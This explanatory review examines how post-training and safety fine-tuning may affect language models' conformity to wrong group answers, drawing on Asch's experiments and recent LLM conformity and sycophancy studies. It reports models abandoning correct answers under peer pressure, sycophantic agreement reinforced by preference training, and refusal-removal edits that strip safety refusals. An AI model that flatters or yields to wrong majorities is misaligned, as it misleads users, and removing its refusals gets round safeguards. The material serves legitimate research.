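# How safety fine-tuning affects social behaviour and conformity in language models

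## What safety training is and why it could change conformity

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Before releasing one as a chat assistant, its developer trains it further to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly and refuse harmful requests. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training meant to make the model refuse such requests and behave acceptably. In social psychology, conformity means shifting an answer or action towards those of several others. Developers now run models in groups, where each model's input includes what the others wrote. The question is whether training a model to behave well towards a single user changes how far it conforms to a group.

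*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models abandon correct answers when a group gives a wrong one. Each model answered the 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions in a set called BenchForm, first alone and then below the answers of six confederates, scripted participants who all chose the same wrong option. With the confederates' answers shown, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The share was 39.7% for Google's Gemma2-27B and 10.0% for Meta's Llama3.1-405B. These shares probably overstate conformity a little, because they count every wrong answer, including any that differed from the confederates' choice.

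All three models are old now, and the gap between them matters more than the percentages. The fourfold difference may not come from safety training, because the models also differ in size and in the text they were trained on. Weng and colleagues did not compare the same model with and without safety training.

### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues documents and has not yet been trained to please users or follow rules. Training on text prediction alone gives some reason to expect conformity. If a transcript shows six participants answering "B", the most likely seventh answer may well be another "B", because people in human writing often agree with earlier speakers and repeated patterns in text tend to continue. So a fine-tuned model that conforms did not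 necessarily learn to do so from fine-tuning.

Everything after this stage is post-training. It commonly begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses. This training rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so whether the model learns to politely correct a mistaken questioner or to go along with them depends on which behaviour the demonstrations show.

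In preference training, a human rater, or another model following written guidelines, compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, while keeping the model fairly close to where it started. DPO does not separately check whether a response is true, so it reinforces a response preferred for its flattery in the same way as one preferred for its correctness.

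In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score often comes from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings, so training favours responses that suit the raters' tastes. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the result is right or the code passes its tests, in which case agreeing with someone helps only if that person is correct.

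Safety training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to make a nerve agent, and for answering harmless questions that merely sound alarming. It is mostly mixed into the rest of the assistant's training rather than added at the end. Developers use instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning for safety as well as for other purposes, so a refusal can serve as a demonstration, as the preferred response in a pair, or as a response that earns a high score. The same batch may contain requests for malware and requests for help with a spreadsheet, and developers often go through the stages in several rounds.

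In most research, a "safety-tuned model" is one that has been through its developer's whole post-training, so any difference from the base model could come from any part of that process. To attribute a difference to safety training in particular, researchers have to vary the safety training and keep the rest of post-training the same.

### Asch's line experiments

The six wrong answers in BenchForm follow a design from the 1950s. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, gathered seven to nine male students in a classroom for what he described as a test of visual judgment. One card showed a single line and another showed three, and each student in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line (Asch, 1955, *Opinions and Social Pressure*). All but one of the students were confederates. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, known as the critical trials, the confederates all named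 the same wrong line.

The majority's errors were easy to see. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), the fuller account, reports that the line the majority chose was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and that students who judged alone were right more than 99% of the time. The real subject sat in the next-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else before he spoke. Asch told the confederates not to argue with him, look straight at him or act surprised. They answered correctly on the remaining six trials, which made them seem trustworthy.

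Most accounts say that subjects in Asch's experiments went along with the majority on about 32% of critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) takes this figure from Asch's first report, of 1951, along with his best-known variation, in which the rate fell to about 5.5% when one other person in the room gave the correct answer. Asch's 1955 article, which covers 123 subjects, gives slightly different numbers but also shows that one ally removed most of the effect. Its subjects yielded in 36.8% of their critical judgments, and a truthful partner cut their errors by three quarters.

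In Asch's experiments, the size of the majority mattered less than whether it was unanimous. Subjects erred in 3.6% of judgments against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three. Errors fell to 9% when a dissenter broke the unanimity, even though the dissenter picked a line still worse than the majority's. When a truthful partner joined the majority halfway through, the subject's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner.

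Retellings of Asch's experiments tend to leave out how often subjects resisted the group. About a quarter of them never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classic studies, points out that roughly 68% of the answers on critical trials were independent. Asch warned against a theory of social influence that treats submission as the only outcome.

Human conformity on Asch's task is not fixed at a third. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, analysed 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task or a similar one, and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average error rate of 25% across 44 strict replications from that analysis. In their own experiment in Bern, with five confederates, the error rate was 33%, or 25% when they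 paid subjects for correct answers. Any claim that a model is more conformist than people therefore has to specify which people and under what conditions.

### Why people go along, and what else resembles it

Asch interviewed every subject afterwards, and in *Group Pressure and the Modification of Judgments* (1952) he called these interviews an indispensable source of evidence. Some of the subjects who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

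In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard gave these motives for conforming the names researchers still use. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say as evidence about reality, as when a stranger in a foreign station follows the crowd to the exit. Normative influence leads people to meet others' expectations, whatever they privately believe, as when a committee member votes for a plan he thinks foolish to avoid seeming difficult.

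Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two using Asch's line-judging task. Some subjects answered aloud in front of three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so that in principle nobody could tell whose answer was whose. Over 24 critical trials, subjects who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction, and anonymous subjects made 5.92. When the experimenters told anonymous subjects that they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47, although every error now hurt the team's chances.

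Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard admit that many subjects did not realise they were anonymous, which may be part of the reason. Informational influence could also have contributed. In Deutsch and Gerard's view, when several people with working eyes look at the same card and agree, their agreement is strong evidence, and a reasonable person should give it weight. Asch's result is more commonly read as fear of standing out. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text from an organisation for open research, explains it by the wish to avoid rejection and notes that the task left little real uncertainty.

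For a language model, the distinction between informational and normative conformity has to rest on behaviour, since there is no reason to assume that a program fears ridicule. Conformity counts as informational when it increases with the reliability of the others, and normative when it increases because the others will see or judge the answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds in up to five of six models.

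Conformity is easy to confuse with sycophancy and obedience. Sycophancy is agreeing with the user's view or wish, whatever its merit. Obedience is doing something because an authority orders it. The classic case is Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Suppose the right answer is A. A model that switches to B is sycophantic if it does so because the user remarks "I'm fairly sure it's B", obedient if an operator's instruction to answer B made it switch, and conforming if it switches because six other participants said B. Soffer and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from conformity by the source of the pressure. In a conformity test, the peers agree among themselves and nobody addresses the model.

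Deferring to a user and conforming to peers are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A language model receives peers' answers as text, and experimenters commonly put that text in the user's message, as Bito and colleagues did. A model that has learned in training to trust the user's message might therefore follow the peers for the same reason it follows the user.

### Three expectations

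The most pessimistic prediction is that post-training makes a model more agreeable and therefore more conformist. Raters prefer responses that agree with them, so preference training teaches the model to agree, and a model that has learned to yield to one person may yield more readily to a group. Soffer and colleagues showed twelve models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models conformed in 13.3% of trials when the peers were unlabelled, and in 4.2% when a label placed the peers in an arbitrary rival group ("green" against the model's "blue"). When the label said that the peers were human and the model an AI, the rate was 11.8%, which is not reliably different from the unlabelled case. The researchers suggest that alignment training (training a model to act as its developers and users intend) may reward deference to humans so heavily that models don't discount human opinions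 as they do those of other outsiders.

They did not test the idea, and they offer a more mundane alternative, that the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human all along. In the same comparison, seven AI peers led the models into error in 17.4% of trials, more often than seven humans did, which is also hard to reconcile with deference to humans.

Post-training could instead make answers firmer. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks rewards only correct answers, and some developers also train models to follow written principles, including honesty. A few of Asch's subjects came to believe that the majority was right but still reported what they saw because they felt obliged to. A model trained to be honest might behave similarly.

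Greater competence would also help a model resist conformity. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that people conform more easily when they are unsure, and their face-to-face subjects did make more errors when the lines were removed before anyone answered (4.08 on average, against 3.00 with the lines in view). Models show a similar pattern. With six confederates, Alibaba's small Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers in BenchForm, and the much larger Qwen2-72B lost 28.9%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. None of these effects involves safety training, so a tuned model could resist a crowd better than its base model merely because it is better at the questions.

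However, a model that rarely changes its answers to match a wrong majority may also rarely change them when the majority is right. Weng and colleagues ran the test again with six confederates who gave the right answer. Qwen2-7B then corrected 98.7% of the answers it had got wrong alone. Llama3.1-70B, which had abandoned only 9.2% of its correct answers when the majority was wrong, corrected just 12.0% of its mistakes.

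The last forecast is that safety training has very little effect on conformity. In a typical training example, a single user asks for something harmful and the model declines. In a BenchForm transcript nobody asks for anything harmful; six participants are wrong about a logic puzzle, so there is nothing to refuse. The same could be true in a more worrying setting, where a model's peers are doing damage but none of them asks it to do anything it could refuse. On this view conformity comes from pretraining and general assistant training, and removing the refusals would leave it about the same. The argument assumes that training a model to refuse changes only its refusals, but such training sometimes affects other behaviour too.

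These predictions can all be true of the same model because they concern different parts of its training. Preference training might raise conformity while reinforcement learning on checkable problems lowers it and the safety examples have no effect. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant would then show only the net effect. A net effect near zero could mean that training changed nothing or that two large effects cancelled out.

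## How conformity is measured in a language model

Most tests of conformity in language models, like BenchForm, replace Asch's lines with quiz questions and measure how often the model's answer moves towards the group's. Studies differ in what they count and what they compare it with, and these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Asking alone and asking again

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure formally. The model first answers each question alone. If a question has a right answer, the researchers keep the question only if the model answered it correctly, since a wrong answer could come from either a false fact the model had learned or a guess. They then choose a wrong answer and write a new dialogue in which every participant before the model gives that answer. The model answers as participant number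 p, so with p = 7 it first reads six identical wrong answers.

Two shares describe what happens over the whole set of questions, S, which contains |S| questions:

- Conformity level: CLₚ = (questions on which the model now answers c) ÷ |S|
- Resistance level: RLₚ = (questions on which the model repeats the answer it gave alone) ÷ |S|

The conformity and resistance levels need not add up to 100%, because the model can also switch to a third answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right when asked alone. After seeing six confederates answer, it gives their answer on 30 questions, keeps its own on 60 and gives a different wrong answer on 10. Its conformity level is 30% and its resistance level is 60%. BenchForm's conformity rate counts every correct answer that turns wrong, so the same behaviour would score 40%. On an object-counting task and the factual questions in PopQA, Zhu and colleagues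 found a significant number of answers that were neither correct nor the confederates'.

A longer prompt full of other people's answers might confuse a model without making it conform. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran a control in which the other participants disagreed with one another, each giving a wrong answer picked at random. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, hardly changed as they added disagreeing participants, but it fell sharply when the participants were unanimous. Agreement therefore matters, but the control doesn't show whether it has to come from participants, because a unanimous dialogue also repeats one answer six times.

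In the basic version, each confederate gives only an answer. Conformity rose when the confederates spoke in ordinary sentences ("I think it is Kings") and rose further when they sounded sure. Hesitant confederates had less influence on two of the four model families and more on the other two. Models also conformed more often on harder material. Across 57 school and university subjects, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy and conformity level had a correlation of −0.777.

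That last result complicates any comparison between models. Each model is tested only on the questions it answered correctly alone, so a model that got more right is tested on more hard questions. Zhu and colleagues found less conformity in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but the two versions answered slightly different sets of questions.

### When the peers are right

Weng and colleagues call BenchForm's two versions wrong guidance and correct guidance, after the answer the peers give, and score them with different denominators:

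- Wrong guidance: (questions right alone and wrong with peers) ÷ (questions right alone)
- Correct guidance: (questions wrong alone and right with peers) ÷ (questions wrong alone)

A single rate of changed answers does not show whether the model was misled or corrected. A model that changes 20% of its answers could be abandoning correct answers or fixing wrong ones.

BenchForm also gives the peers a track record. In its doubt protocol, the peers answer several earlier questions wrongly and then answer the final one correctly. Llama3.1-70B, which seldom gave in to wrong guidance, abandoned 73.5% of its correct answers in this condition, even though all six peers gave the same answers. Weng and colleagues also report this as a conformity rate, because their formula measures only how often right answers become wrong, but it looks more like distrust of the peers.

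*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how often peers mislead a model with how often they correct it. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, saw six peers' answers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models then abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and fixed 32.7% of their mistakes. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. The share of mistakes they fixed rose only to 51.5% when all six peers were right.

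Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they caution that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder and that the peers offered no reasoning that might have helped it. Mistral-7B was an exception, with correct peers adding 15.5 points to the repairs and wrong peers adding only 9.6 points to the losses. The mixed group used as the baseline also favours the right answer, which has more votes than any other, so some mistakes were already being repaired before the comparison began.

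*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) argues that accepting good corrections and refusing bad ones is no easier for a model than knowing the right answer in the first place. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so any filter that catches harmful revisions has to detect whether the first answer was right. Such a filter can use the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or its internal activations. Hu measured how well these signals separate right first answers from wrong ones using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

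Hu then shifted the models' activations along the direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but in the usable range harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together, with a gap of less than five percentage points.

The first half of the argument is true by definition, and the second uses small samples (one combination of model and question set contained only 35 revisions). The formula also counts a change from one wrong answer to another as beneficial. The result still matters for comparing models before and after training, because a study that measures only conformity to wrong peers would count a general unwillingness to revise as an improvement.

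### Lines, colours and dots

Anyone with normal eyesight could do Asch's original task, which isn't true of quiz questions. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) returns to visual tasks, using models that accept images. One task shows a reference line and two comparison lines, A and B. The others ask the model to match a colour or compare numbers of dots. The models answer correctly when alone. The researchers then list the answers of N other participants, all wrong, and measure the probability the model assigns to the wrong letter. Because there are only two options, the group's answer is the only wrong one the model can give.

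Most models became steadily more likely to err as the number of participants rose towards ten, and some came close to following the group every time. In a few of the larger models, the error rate levelled off at three or four participants, as it does in people. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, the model the researchers studied most closely, a group in which a fifth of the answers were correct had much less influence than a unanimous one, and an evenly split group had almost none.

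Harder images produced more conformity, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Some of this may be ordinary error, since conformity was measured as the probability of a wrong answer and a model is more likely to err when two colours are nearly identical. Surprisingly, a model's confidence in the right answer did not consistently reduce conformity, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less on questions where they had been confident.

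In the single-author preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three open models a text version of Asch's line-judging task with five confederates. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, conformity was 0%. When the prompt said this was a replication of Asch's conformity experiment, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rose to 83.3%, while the two Llama models still did not conform. In some of its conforming responses, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct line and then said it would follow the consensus.

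Descriptions of Asch's experiment are common in the text that models learn from, so gpt-oss-120B may have been reproducing the famous result. It may also have treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Either would be a problem for other studies, whose prompts often hint at an experiment. Zhu and colleagues, for example, told their models they were taking part in an experiment, but not which one. Bose's result doesn't explain away the visual findings, because the two studies used different models and one gave the lines as text. But a change in conformity after fine-tuning could be a change in how readily a model plays the role the prompt suggests.

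### How much of the effect needs a speaker

A prompt in which six peers give the same answer shows the model that other people hold a view, and it also repeats that answer six times. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated these two factors by removing the peers from the prompt while keeping the answer.

The researchers tested six open, instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using the same pool of questions as Qu and colleagues. Each model answered a question once, and the researchers recorded the wrong option to which it gave the highest probability. They then inserted six lines asserting that option and asked again. In the condition without a speaker, each line read only "The answer is B". Other conditions attributed the same answer to numbered people, to named peers chatting informally, or to a panel of expert professors. Two further conditions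 asserted no answer, and one asserted an option that did not exist.

| Inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost | Points above a plain second asking |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (plain second asking) | 10.3% | 0 |
| Answer option that does not exist | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.4 |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 47.1 |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% | 56.2 |
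| Six named peers | 66.8% | 56.5 |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 69.1 |

The models abandon almost four in five of their correct answers when the inserted text is attributed to an expert panel, but the attribution explains only a small part of this. They abandon 10.3% when simply asked again, which leaves 69.1 points for the inserted text. The same text with no speaker accounts for 56.2 of those points, and the panel adds the remaining 12.9, or about 19% of the effect. Attributing the text to named peers adds a negligible 0.3 points, and attributing it to numbered people makes it less persuasive than giving no speaker.

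Even the 12.9 points may not reflect pressure to fit in. On questions where the models' confidence was below 90%, the word "Expert" added only 1.9 points, and the sentence introducing the panel of professors added another 8.8. When the wrong answer was presented as a retrieved reference, with no person involved, the loss was 80.4%, about the same as with the panel. Hu and Qu infer that the models treat the inserted text as evidence and give it more weight when it looks authoritative. Deutsch and Gerard would call this informational influence.

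Even a single wrong answer can change a model's answer. In a smaller test with two of the models, one unattributed wrong answer overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and one from a named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six lines, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%. A model that sees several agents agree may therefore be responding largely to the text of the answer, and little to the number of independent sources behind it.

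There are reasons not to take the subtraction too literally. It assumes that adding a speaker leaves the effect of the bare text unchanged, but numbered people lowered the total by 9.1 points. A speaker can evidently make a claim less credible as well as more, so the net figure may combine influences in both directions. The average also covers large differences between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, numbered people added 9.2 points to the effect of the bare text and experts added 29.7. For Qwen2.5-7B, numbered people reduced it by 30.9 points.

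A model trained to defer to its user might also take an unattributed statement as the user's own. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by placing the answer in a corrupted log file, and the models still lost 67.7% of their correct answers. This makes deference to the user less likely to be the main cause, though a user who pastes in a log file might still seem to be vouching for it.

The researchers hid the answer options and let two of the models reply freely. When simply asked again, these models abandoned nearly half of their correct answers. The unattributed text overturned 75.4%, which was 26.5 points more, and the expert panel added only another 2.1 points.

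Simply asking the question a second time also casts doubt on the claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct. In Hu and Qu's data, models corrected 7.6% of their wrong answers when simply asked again and 63.4% when six named peers gave the right answer, a gain of 55.8 points. Named peers who were wrong increased the loss of right answers by 56.5 points, so the two effects are almost the same size when measured from this baseline. The asymmetry that Qu and colleagues reported may be due in good part to a baseline group that already favoured the right answer.

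Hu and Qu recommend that any conformity study report the rate when the question is simply asked again, the rate when the prompt contains an assertion with no speaker, the rate when the assertion has a speaker, and the difference between the last two. BenchForm and most of the other tests described here lack the condition with no speaker. If fine-tuning lowers a model's score on such a test, the model may have become more independent of its peers, or only better at ignoring stray assertions in its prompt.

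### One question, a hundred times

Counting changed answers also fails to measure how far a model's preferences shift. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, so a test that records only the most probable one can count a small shift as conformity and a large one as independence. For example, a model that favours A over B by 51% to 49% can switch to B under slight pressure, while one that favours A by 95% can drop to 55% and still answer A.

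Bellina and colleagues avoid this by reading the probabilities directly, but the companies behind the most capable models generally don't allow that. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, instead estimated the probabilities from repeated completions. They had six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill in the missing word in ten sentences, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times each. They counted a word as preferred if the model wrote it at least five times. Another model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its favourite.

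Next came multiple-choice questions, each pairing two of these words alongside two fillers. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that n other participants had all chosen the word it picked less often. The conformity shift is the difference between the two shares:

Δₙ = (share choosing the group's word after n participants) − (share choosing that word alone)

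If a model picks a word in 10 of 100 trials alone and in 59 of 100 after the group's answers, the shift is 49 points. The average shift was also 49 points with ten participants when the group backed another of the model's preferred words. For words the model had never written, the shift against its favourite was 30 points when the meaning was close, 24 when it was moderately close and 0 when it was far. As participants were added, most of the growth in the shift came by the fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 moved least towards its other preferred words, by 33 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved most, by 73.

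Current models still move towards a group, but in this test they did so only when the group's answer was reasonable. It is debatable whether this counts as conformity in Asch's sense. Someone who writes "relentless" and then accepts "ruthless" because ten others prefer it has not denied something they can plainly see. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call the shift towards a preferred word informational and the shift towards an unwritten one closer to normative, but they say these are labels for two settings and don't claim that a model feels social pressure. The labels are a stretch, since nothing in the second setting gives the model more reason to want acceptance. They also didn't run a version without speakers, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the shift depended on the other participants.

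### Being right and fitting in

Detecting normative conformity requires changing what the group will see or do while keeping its answers the same. Bito and colleagues did this with a question that has no right answer, whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room. The prompt places the model in a meeting of 20 people, assigns it a private preference for one fruit and reports that several colleagues prefer the other. In one version the vote is secret, and in the other everyone will see the model's name beside its vote. The researchers treat the difference in conformity between the two versions as normative.

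The objection about speakers mostly does not apply to this comparison, because the colleagues' answers appear in both prompts and any effect of the repeated text should cancel out. With four colleagues, four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 did not, but its conformity rose substantially when the prompt said that the vote would count towards its performance review. Five models conformed more under that condition. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, also did not respond to being told that the colleagues had inspected the room's walls and lighting, which was the test for informational influence.

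Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but mostly at settings that make a model give nearly the same reply each time, so the repetitions are little evidence of how it would respond to other wordings. A sentence about a performance review may also hint at what the user wants. A model trained to pick up such hints would conform more without having anything like a wish for acceptance.

Bellina and colleagues made a similar comparison on their picture task, which has right answers. Most of their models conformed more when responses were public than when they were private, and a few showed little or no difference. Two quite different tasks therefore gave similar results, although both depend on telling the model who will see its response.

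Conformity can also be measured without an audience. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave models private information along with public information from others, and examined cases where the two conflicted but were equally strong. A model that responded only to the strength of the evidence would favour neither. In an investment task and a medical one, the models followed their private information more often, the opposite of what normative influence predicts. They favoured the public information only in a legal task, where uncertainty was greatest. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that uncertainty brings out something like normative conformity. But the tasks also differ in subject matter, and a model might have learned to follow precedent in law for reasons unrelated to fitting in.

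## How a comparison can isolate the effect of safety training

When a tuned model gives in to a wrong majority less often than its base model does, safety training is only one possible explanation. Researchers compare models in four main ways, each of which rules out some of the other explanations.

| Comparison | Same on both sides | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its finished assistant | Size, pretraining data | Everything in post-training, capability, familiarity with the prompt format |
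| Successive checkpoints of one model | Size, pretraining data, all earlier stages | Everything that went into the newest stage |
| A tuned model and a copy with one behaviour altered | Size, pretraining data, post-training | Damage from the editing, mismatched files or software |
| Released models ranked by presumed safety training | The test | Size, capability, release date, undisclosed training data, the amount of every kind of training |

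### A base model and its finished assistant

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measured how often a stray hint, such as the user's own guess, overturned a correct answer. Both versions received the same prompts, so only their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) differed.

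Identical prompts can still favour one version. A base model may have had little training on the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's in a chat prompt. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt in one of their three benchmarks and scored only the coherent replies. This is fairer to the base model, but the two versions then differ in their prompts and in which replies are scored, as well as in their training.

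Another option is to run every model in both the plain and chat formats, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They measured each model's preference for its answer over the runner-up in logits, a logarithmic scale on which a lead of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 had about the same lead in both formats. The tuned version of Mistral led by 5 to 8 logits in the plain format and by 14 to 16 in the chat format. Researchers who tested only the chat format would attribute Mistral's larger lead to its training, when it depends partly on the prompt format.

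How much differences in capability affect the comparison depends on the questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Yao and colleagues found that each finished assistant scored within three percentage points of its base model. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 41% to 58%. A conformity test built on MMLU, unlike one built on TruthfulQA, would therefore compare two models with about equal knowledge.

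The effect of tuning can vary with model size, so a comparison between two versions of the same size may not hold at other sizes. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 23 pairs under several kinds of pressure and compared the models under the kind that hurt each one most. The tuned version held up better in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Two careful studies, one of a small pair and one of a large pair, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about tuning.

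Some base models may also have learned from assistants already. In four of the five families that Gupta and colleagues tested, the base model gave in on fewer than 4% as many questions as the tuned version. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model gave in on about 50% more questions than the tuned version. This may be because Alibaba had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, though the researchers could not test this. Most developers don't publish their pretraining text, so outsiders usually can't check whether tuned models helped produce it.

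Even a well-matched pair, though, shows only the effect of post-training as a whole.

### Successive checkpoints

A few developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, which lets researchers trace a change to one stage. But a stage can contain very different kinds of data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the open model OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before it. They then repeated the DPO stage separately on two parts of its data. In one part, a large model had written the preferred responses and a much smaller model had written the rejected ones. Training on that part produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the other, in which a GPT model had judged the responses. The effect therefore depended on how the developer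 had built the response pairs, so it would be too broad to conclude that DPO raises sycophancy in general.

Researchers could use the same method to isolate the effect of safety training by repeating a training stage without its safety examples and keeping everything else the same. They would need the full training data and enough computing power to rerun the stage, and they would have to do this for each stage that contains safety examples.

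Checkpoint studies can disagree even about the same model. Yang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 and found that DPO raised its sycophancy by only 2 to 4 points on their three benchmarks. They concluded that preference training plays a secondary role. However, the model already scored between 60% and 84% on those benchmarks before DPO, so its scores could not have doubled, and the tests had less room to detect a large effect.

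### A copy with one behaviour altered

Refusal removal starts with a fully trained assistant model. The person editing the model finds a direction in its internal activations that is associated with refusing, then changes the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction. The original and edited models otherwise share the same post-training, so this is the most direct of the four comparisons for studying refusals.

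Comparing a safety-trained model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed is a less direct test of safety training than comparing it with a version that never had the training. Safety training might also have made the model more independent of its peers, and that independence might survive in both copies. A study that found no difference in conformity between them would then show that conformity doesn't depend on the ability to refuse, but safety training could still have affected conformity.

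Editing a model to remove refusals can also change its other behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared stock and edited versions of two models, from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, on predicting whether share prices would rise or fall. Fafuła first confirmed that the editing had worked by giving the models six sensitive prompts. The stock models refused nearly all of them, and the edited copies refused between none and 17%. The prediction task gives no reason to refuse, and neither stock model refused it. Yet the edited copies predicted a rise more often than the stock models, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

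The edited copies still followed instructions almost as well as the originals, so general damage probably doesn't explain the shift. The shift could still have come either from removing refusals in particular or from disturbing the weights at all. Testing an equally large edit in a random direction would help to show which. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control when they adjusted models' activations to undo the effect of misleading hints. Adjustments in their chosen direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the hints caused, while adjustments in a random direction corrected fewer than 5%.

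Technical problems can also produce a difference between the two versions. The edited Gemma copy came with an outdated chat template (the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads), which garbled the instructions. Fafuła threw out those results and reran the copy with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, he compared two versions of a model that had been compressed with different software, and the main finding did not hold up when he used uncompressed versions.

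### Why ordinary tasks belong in the test

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared four stock models with less restricted copies that other people had made from them. Each model worked as an agent on 30 security tasks, using software tools over many steps. For the larger of two Gemma 4 models, the less restricted copy succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the stock model in 0.7%. This difference alone does not show that safety training held the stock model back.

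David and Gervais had set four conditions for drawing that conclusion:

- The less restricted copy succeeds more often.
- The stock model refuses or holds back more, or leaves out more of the security work.
- The stock model's failures come at steps that security work requires, and are not just general trouble with planning or tools.
- Ordinary coding tasks do not show a similar gap.

The Gemma models clearly failed the last condition. The less restricted copy of the larger model succeeded in 40.0% of runs on one set of ordinary coding tasks and 37.5% on a second set, while the stock model succeeded in none on either. The smaller Gemma model showed the same pattern. The larger stock model also refused nothing in the security runs. In the two pairs from other model families, the less restricted copy did slightly worse than the stock model on the security tasks.

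A model with 31 billion parameters failed all 100 ordinary coding runs, probably more because of the software around the test than because of the coding. If the researchers had run only the security tasks, this weakness would have looked like an effect of safety training.

A conformity study needs controls for the same reason, such as repeating the question and presenting the answer without a speaker, as Hu and Qu recommend. In a simulated social network where other members do harm, researchers could also run a version where the members do something harmless. If a model without refusals also joins the harmless activity more readily, it has become more imitative in general, and its greater willingness to join in harm isn't specific to safety.

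### Ranking models that developers have released

Many researchers have access only to finished models. Some compare models from different developers, or different generations from one developer, and rank them by how much safety training they are thought to have had. The top-ranked model is often also larger, newer and better at answering the test questions. Newer models have learned from more recent text, which may include published conformity experiments, and may have gone through kinds of training that did not exist when the older ones came out.

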